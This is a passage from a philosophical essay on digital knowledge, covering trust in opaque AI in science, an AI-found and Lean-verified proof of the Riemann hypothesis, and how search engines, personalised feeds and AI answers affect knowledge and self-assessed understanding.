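Koskinen argues that opaque AI creates a problem for science even when it is reliable. Scientists work in teams where nobody can check everything, so they have to trust one another. On a view that Koskinen considers widely accepted, they can only place this trust in people who can take responsibility for their work and could betray those who rely on it. Scientists can use instruments without breaking this chain of trust because someone understands how the instruments work. A biologist who does not know how her microscope works can trust the people who designed it. If a neural network is essentially opaque, nobody fully understands how it reaches its results. Koskinen concludes that nobody can then take full responsibility for those results, which breaks the chain of trust between people.

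Koskinen considers ways to repair the chain by treating a scientist and her instrument as a single extended agent. Pritchard and Orestis Palermos allow this only if the scientist can monitor the instrument, which she cannot fully do if it is opaque. Clark does not require constant monitoring, but Koskinen thinks that dropping this requirement also gives up the kind of responsibility that trust between scientists depends on.

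Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that Koskinen sets too high a standard for responsibility. Parents are responsible for damage caused by a three-year-old whose brain they do not understand. Scientists do not fully understand their own minds either, and the reasons they give for a conclusion may be rationalisations. If responsibility required complete understanding, nobody could take responsibility for a human researcher's work, not even the researcher. Peters thinks people need only design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Scientific communities already use outside checks to deal with the opacity of human minds, and independent auditors could do the same for AI. Peters adds that many AI methods are transparent and, on some kinds of data, work as well as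 opaque ones.

Peters is right that responsibility cannot require complete understanding, and that saying otherwise could give developers an excuse for faulty products. But the comparison with human minds does not show how good the outside checks are. Scientists designed the checks on their colleagues from long experience of carelessness, wishful thinking and fraud, and they have less experience with errors such as a machine classifying a coloured patch as a toaster. Peters concedes that auditing of AI may not yet be as thorough as the controls on scientists, so much of the disagreement is about whether people can build checks that are independent enough.

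### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have an unusually good check of this kind. Carter's book came out almost three years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so applying his questions to that proof goes beyond what he wrote. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function have real part ½, apart from those at negative even numbers. The zeros contain detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as *Understanding AI* reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026).

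*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The communities certified it as correct the day after its release, following several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), along with a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November.

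Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true without having to trust Claude. A small program at the core of Lean checks each step against fixed rules of logic. It did not learn these rules from data, so there is no reason to expect it to miss the same errors Claude does. People still have to check that this program is sound, that the proof makes no extra assumptions and that the formal statement matches what Riemann meant. Experts can examine these things themselves, so the regress can stop there.

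The proof also supports part of Peters's reply to Koskinen. Peters distinguishes how scientists discover an idea from how they justify it, and argues that opacity in discovery is often harmless. Nobody can fully trace how Claude found the proof, but its justification is public, and people who understand Lean can take responsibility for checking it. Most uses of AI in science have no equivalent check. A doctor, for example, cannot run a diagnosis through a program that certifies every step from the scan to the disease.

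Understanding why the hypothesis is true is harder. A person reading one line a minute for forty hours a week would need about 136 years to read the first version and about 32 weeks to read the shorter one. Even someone who followed every line might miss the main ideas, just as a chess player can check every move of a game without seeing the plan. Ten weeks before the proof appeared, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026) that AI can solve major problems. But they argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding, and that AI companies harm the field by treating famous problems as benchmarks.

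Their view resembles a distinction that Kallestrup and Cavasin find in Sosa's work. Sosa contrasts practical questions, on which people can defer to authorities, with humanistic questions about value, on which they want to understand the answer for themselves. Kallestrup and Cavasin consider this too simple, because people have reason both to defer and to think for themselves in each domain. Mathematics fits their criticism well. Mathematicians who had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis can now drop that assumption without understanding the new proof. But a number theorist who wants to know why the zeros lie where they do cannot find out by deferring.

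Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries that people who get reliable answers from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, will lose the incentive to understand those answers. Unlike Sosa, Hila uses "reflective knowledge" to mean true belief held with access to good reasons. To have it, people must understand the basis for a claim or, failing that, assess the reliability of its source. Hila adds that people have a duty to apply these standards in their own areas of competence. The Lean checks meet the second standard. The duty suggests that number theorists should also try to understand the proof, while other people can reasonably rely on them and on Lean.

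Hila also claims that language models only transmit information whose justification people have already established. The Riemann proof is a clear exception, since nobody had established the result before, but it does not remove the worry about incentives. Unlike the weights in AlphaZero's network, the proof is written in steps that mathematicians can study, shorten and explain to one another. They are more likely to do that work if their profession rewards it after a machine has supplied the answer.

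## How search engines and personalised feeds can undermine knowledge and understanding

A search engine ranks pages in answer to a question. A personalised feed supplies posts, stories and videos that a person didn't ask for but that software predicts they will want. In *Digital Knowledge*, Carter asks whether people can lose digital knowledge in special ways, and whether the growth of the datasphere could make knowledge harder to get. Search engines and feeds are relevant to both questions because they largely determine what people read.

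### What kind of source a search engine is

Philosophers call what people tell one another testimony. Facts learned from a web page usually come from testimony, because a person wrote the page. Grindrod (2019), in *Computational Beliefs*, contrasts this with learning about a traffic jam from Google Maps, which calculates how fast cars are moving from phones' location data, without anyone telling the driver about the jam. Grindrod argues that the driver can still have a justified belief, since the system is reliable and it makes sense to take another road. AI-written answers, which search engines now often put above the list of pages, are harder to classify because people wrote much of the text the AI was trained on, but nobody asserted the answer itself.

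Ranking also affects how people treat ordinary pages. Ethical Psychology (2022) reproduces the conclusion of a paper that calls search rankings "bent" testimony. Users treat the top results as recommendations and consider them more likely to be true, but it is disputed whether recommending a page amounts to asserting what it says. A friend who hands you a newspaper containing a false story has perhaps done nothing wrong, whereas a friend who tells you something false has misinformed you. Search engines are more like the friend with the newspaper, but people often trust them as if they were vouching for the story.

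Trust in search engines can be misplaced. Michael Lynch gives the example of Google returning creationist answers when asked what happened to the dinosaurs. Grindrod describes two more general worries. Thomas Simpson argued in 2012 that search engines act as "surrogate experts" but are not objective enough for the role, because they personalise their results. Boaz Miller and Isaac Record argue that beliefs based on search results can lack justification because users cannot see how the ranking works. A user can still rely on an opaque ranking if she has some idea of how well it does on the kind of question she is asking. Personalisation makes this harder to judge, because other people's experience may not match hers.

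### A sceptic's argument about the web

A sceptic could adapt the argument about dreaming to the web. Suppose a woman reads on a museum's website that the museum opens at ten. A good fake would look the same, so she cannot rule one out by looking. If knowledge requires her to rule it out, she does not know when the museum opens.

Virtue epistemologists can reject the requirement. If the site is genuine and she is good at recognising genuine sites, her belief is true because of her ability, even though she could not prove it to a sceptic. Grindrod similarly points out that no way of forming beliefs is perfectly reliable, and that even simple deductions sometimes go wrong.

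The sceptical argument about the web is even more troubling than the one about dreams, because we know that fake pages exist but have no evidence that we are usually dreaming. How much this matters depends on which sources a person uses. A sceptic may be right about someone who gets medical advice from anonymous videos but wrong about someone who checks train times with the railway company.

### Three threats to what people know

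Suppose Nadia gets her local news from a personalised feed, which one day shows her an invented report that the library has closed. She believes it, and because a false belief cannot be knowledge, the report has prevented her from knowing whether the library is open. False content can also take away knowledge she already had. If she knew yesterday that the library was open, the report gives her a reason to think otherwise, and such a reason, called a defeater, can undermine her knowledge even if it is false.

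A personalised feed can also mislead people without showing them anything false. Suppose Nadia's town had 40 burglaries last year and has had 30 this year. She saw only 5 of last year's burglaries in her feed, but after she clicked on a story about one in January, it showed her 25 of this year's. She knows that each of the 25 happened, but wrongly concludes that burglary is increasing. Even if it were increasing, she would not know it, because the feed would have given her the same impression either way. The feed's selection therefore prevents her from knowing the overall trend and understanding what is happening in her town. A newspaper can be just as selective, but its readers all see the same selection and can criticise it together, whereas Nadia and her neighbours each see a different feed.

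Finally, suppose she learns that for a year the app has been mixing invented stories with real ones. This discovery is an undercutting defeater that threatens knowledge she already has. Like Roddy after his neighbour's warning, she may keep animal knowledge of the true stories, but she loses reflective knowledge of them until she checks them elsewhere. A false rumour that a good newspaper invents its stories could have the same effect, so people can lose knowledge even if nobody has deceived them about the news itself.

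Digital knowledge is especially vulnerable to this last threat. A single app may be the source of hundreds of beliefs, and one discovery about it casts doubt on them all. Nadia must also remember which beliefs came from the app, or she will go on holding them as confidently as before.

Carter also co-wrote a 2021 article with Mark Alfano and three others about YouTube's system for recommending videos. To show that such a system undermines knowledge, researchers have to find out what it recommends, what people then watch and whether watching changes their beliefs. They can use automated accounts to collect the recommendations, but this can't show whether a viewer believed a conspiracy theory before looking for videos about it.

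### How more information could mean less knowledge

A larger datasphere could do harm even though it contains more truths. In an invented example, a reader accepts 90% of the true items she sees and 20% of the false ones. If she sees 1,000 items, of which 800 are true, she accepts 720 true items and 40 false ones, so about 95% of what she accepts is true.

Now suppose that other people add 3,000 false items. All 800 true ones are still there, but they make up only 20% of the total. She accepts the same 720 true items and 640 false ones, and only about 53% of what she accepts is true. In general, if a share *p* of the items is true, and she accepts a share *a* of the true ones and *b* of the false ones, the share of accepted items that are true is

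*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

The reader is as good a judge as before, but her surroundings have got worse, like those of the driver among the fake barns. At best she has animal knowledge of the truths she accepts, because she can no longer competently regard her own judgement as a good guide.

Growth alone does not have this effect, because the percentages stay the same if true and false items increase at the same rate. The argument works only if falsehoods increase faster, or if feeds show people more of them. Falsehoods plausibly do increase faster, because inventing a story takes less work than checking one. But people do not have to read items at random. A reader who goes straight to a reliable newspaper is largely protected from falsehoods elsewhere, so the danger is greatest for people who let a feed choose what they read.

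A second opinion would also help. Suppose the reader has a friend who judges equally well but makes mistakes independently, and she believes only what both of them accept. They accept 648 of the same true items and 128 of the same false ones, so about 84% of what she believes is true, though she misses 72 truths she would have accepted on her own. This works only if the two make different mistakes, but online, ten pages that seem to confirm a story may all derive from the same report.

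Philosophers disagree about whether to improve readers or the online environment. Richard Heersmink recommends that people develop intellectual virtues for using the internet. *Arrogance and servility online*, a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Humility*, argues that people often gain knowledge through online behaviour that looks arrogant or servile, and that reformers should change the structure of the online environment instead. The numbers above support this view. To get back to 95% by judgement alone, the reader would have to accept only one false item in 80, instead of one in five, without rejecting any more true ones, which few people could learn to do. But changing the environment means giving someone the power to decide which items are false, and they can be wrong too.

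### Whether searching makes people overrate what they know

The psychologists Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil published nine experiments in 2015 which suggest that people confuse what they can find online with what they know themselves. In the basic design, participants considered questions such as how a zip works. Half of them looked up the answers online, while the other half were given the same answers to read. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help. The searchers gave themselves higher ratings.

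In a blog post, *What is Google Doing to Us?* (2017), Carter and the philosopher Emma C. Gordon report that the effect remained when the researchers controlled for time, content and features of the search. It did not come from general overconfidence or from a different idea of what counts as knowledge in the head. In the slides for a talk, *Is Searching the Internet Making us Intellectually Arrogant* (2017), they add that ratings rose even when the search engine returned no answers. Searchers therefore cannot simply have been judging themselves by what they had just learned.

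Adrian Ward reached a similar conclusion in eight studies, as Reynolds reports in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge* (2021). PsyPost's *People attribute information they found online to their own memory* describes two of the experiments. In one, people who used Google on a knowledge test got more answers right than people who didn't, and were more confident in their own memory. In the other, Google users predicted that they would do better on a second test without Google. Their better scores on the first test could explain some of this confidence. Fisher's design avoids that problem because his comparison group had the same answers.

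Some of these experiments directly concern Nadia's problem of remembering which beliefs came from the app. Carter and Gordon report that Fisher's team traced the higher ratings to genuine mistakes about the sources of knowledge. In another of Ward's studies, participants were asked whether they had answered particular questions from memory or with the internet, and Google users often got the source wrong. *Doom Researching* (Adhikari 2026) cites some evidence on the other side, a finding by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner that people who expect to have access to information later may remember where to find it better than the information itself. But someone who remembers which website to use can still think she knows more than she does.

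### Arrogance, humility and extended knowledge

Carter and Gordon ask whether searching could make people intellectually arrogant. They recall the rich Roman Calvisius Sabinus, who bought slaves to memorise epic poetry and thought he deserved the credit when they recited it. Overestimating one's knowledge is not enough for arrogance, as Carter and Gordon point out, so they consider three accounts of what else it involves:

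- An arrogant person infers from his supposed superiority that he is entitled to something he is not, like a college president with two doctorates who corrects professors in every field.
- He treats the fact that a thought is his own as a sign that it is true.
- He infers from a high opinion of himself that he is intellectually superior to other people.

All three require a high opinion of oneself, which searching seems to encourage. But Carter and Gordon question whether Fisher's participants made a mistake. The researchers assumed that personal knowledge is in the head. If extended cognition is true, some of what a person can reach through her phone may already be her own knowledge, depending on how she has used the phone in the past. The experiments did not record this past use, so Carter and Gordon conclude that the participants may have been less confused than the researchers thought.

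This reply does not fit the experiments well. Fisher asked people how well they could explain things without outside help, so knowledge stored in their phones could not make high ratings accurate. The reply also cannot explain why an unsuccessful search raised the ratings. It fits everyday life better, where people who say they know something rarely mean they could manage without a phone.

Carter and Gordon also suggest that internet access might make people humbler. A person who knows that everyone else can look up the same facts has little reason to feel superior for knowing them. Others can also check what she says, and on one account humility means owning one's limitations, which includes being willing to let others check. The suggestion is plausible for dates and capital cities, but less so for disputed subjects, where two people with different personalised results may each find confirmation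 and conclude that the other has not looked properly.

### Passing on what one has just looked up

In *Googled Assertion* (2017), Carter and Gordon examine what happens when people pass on facts they have just looked up. In their example, John knows nothing about Mozart but wants to impress the other guests at a dinner party. When one of them says that Mozart wrote only one piano sonata in a minor key, John secretly checks Wikipedia on his phone and says that there is another, No. 8, from the summer of 1778. Carter and Gordon accept that John knows this, but they think he deserves criticism for bluffing. His remark implies that he knows much more about Mozart than he does, as one further question would reveal.

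Yet other people do much the same without seeming to bluff. At the same table, Clark and Chalmers's Otto discreetly consults his notebook, which contains pages of facts about Mozart, and adds that the composer later left Paris for Munich. A guest called Lilah glances at her smart watch before giving the time and room of a talk next week. Neither could answer a further question from memory. Carter and Gordon explain the difference by extended cognition. Otto and Lilah habitually store information in their devices and consult them as automatically as other people consult their memories, so unlike John, they know the further facts that their remarks imply.

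On one theory of extended cognition that Carter and Gordon discuss, a person and a device form a single system only if each continually affects the other. Lilah updates her calendar as well as reading it, but information mostly travels one way from Google to John, and searching more quickly would not change that. He would come closer to forming such a system with an online music encyclopaedia that he had spent years editing and consulted without thinking.

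Lilah's case has a simpler explanation. Someone who asks her when a talk is wants to know the time and does not care whether she has memorised her timetable, so her answer implies nothing false, even if only what is in her head counts as her knowledge. Otto's case is harder because his remark suggests expertise. Someone who thinks notebooks only support thinking, and are not part of it, may well decide that he is bluffing too, though his illness makes it seem unkind to blame him.

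Despite his bluff, John's listeners can learn a truth from him and so gain animal knowledge. But the bluff misleads them about how far to trust him on Mozart, which bears on their reflective knowledge. It also hides his source, so a guest who reads the same Wikipedia article the next day may think that two independent authorities agree, when John took his claim from that article.

### Answers from AI and the feeling of understanding

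AI systems can explain a topic as well as list pages about it, which might make it easier for people to mistake the system's understanding for their own. Adhikari proposes the term "doom researching" for asking AI systems for one explanation or plan after another without reaching a decision, retaining much or producing anything. He suggests that a fluent answer feels clear, and that users mistake its clarity for their own. He also cites studies in which people did better with AI help but overestimated how well they had done.

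Adhikari represents the problem as a gap between perceived and actual knowledge. In his model, perceived knowledge rises with fluent answers, new information and reassurance. It falls when an answer reveals something the user did not know she was missing, such as a rival theory. Actual knowledge rises when she puts ideas together or explains them to herself, and falls when she lets the system do this for her. Some uses of AI could narrow the gap, as when she asks a chatbot to test her own explanation.

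The model is a set of hypotheses, and Adhikari has not estimated any of its quantities from data. He suggests an experiment comparing people who research a topic without AI, with unrestricted AI, and with AI under rules that make them check sources and explain things for themselves. They would rate their understanding, then recall what they had learned and apply it to new problems. Fisher's design could add a comparison between people who question a chatbot and people who read the same answers on paper. If only those who questioned the chatbot overrated their understanding, the cause would be the act of asking. If both groups did, the more likely cause would be fluent explanations, and a well-written textbook could have the same effect.
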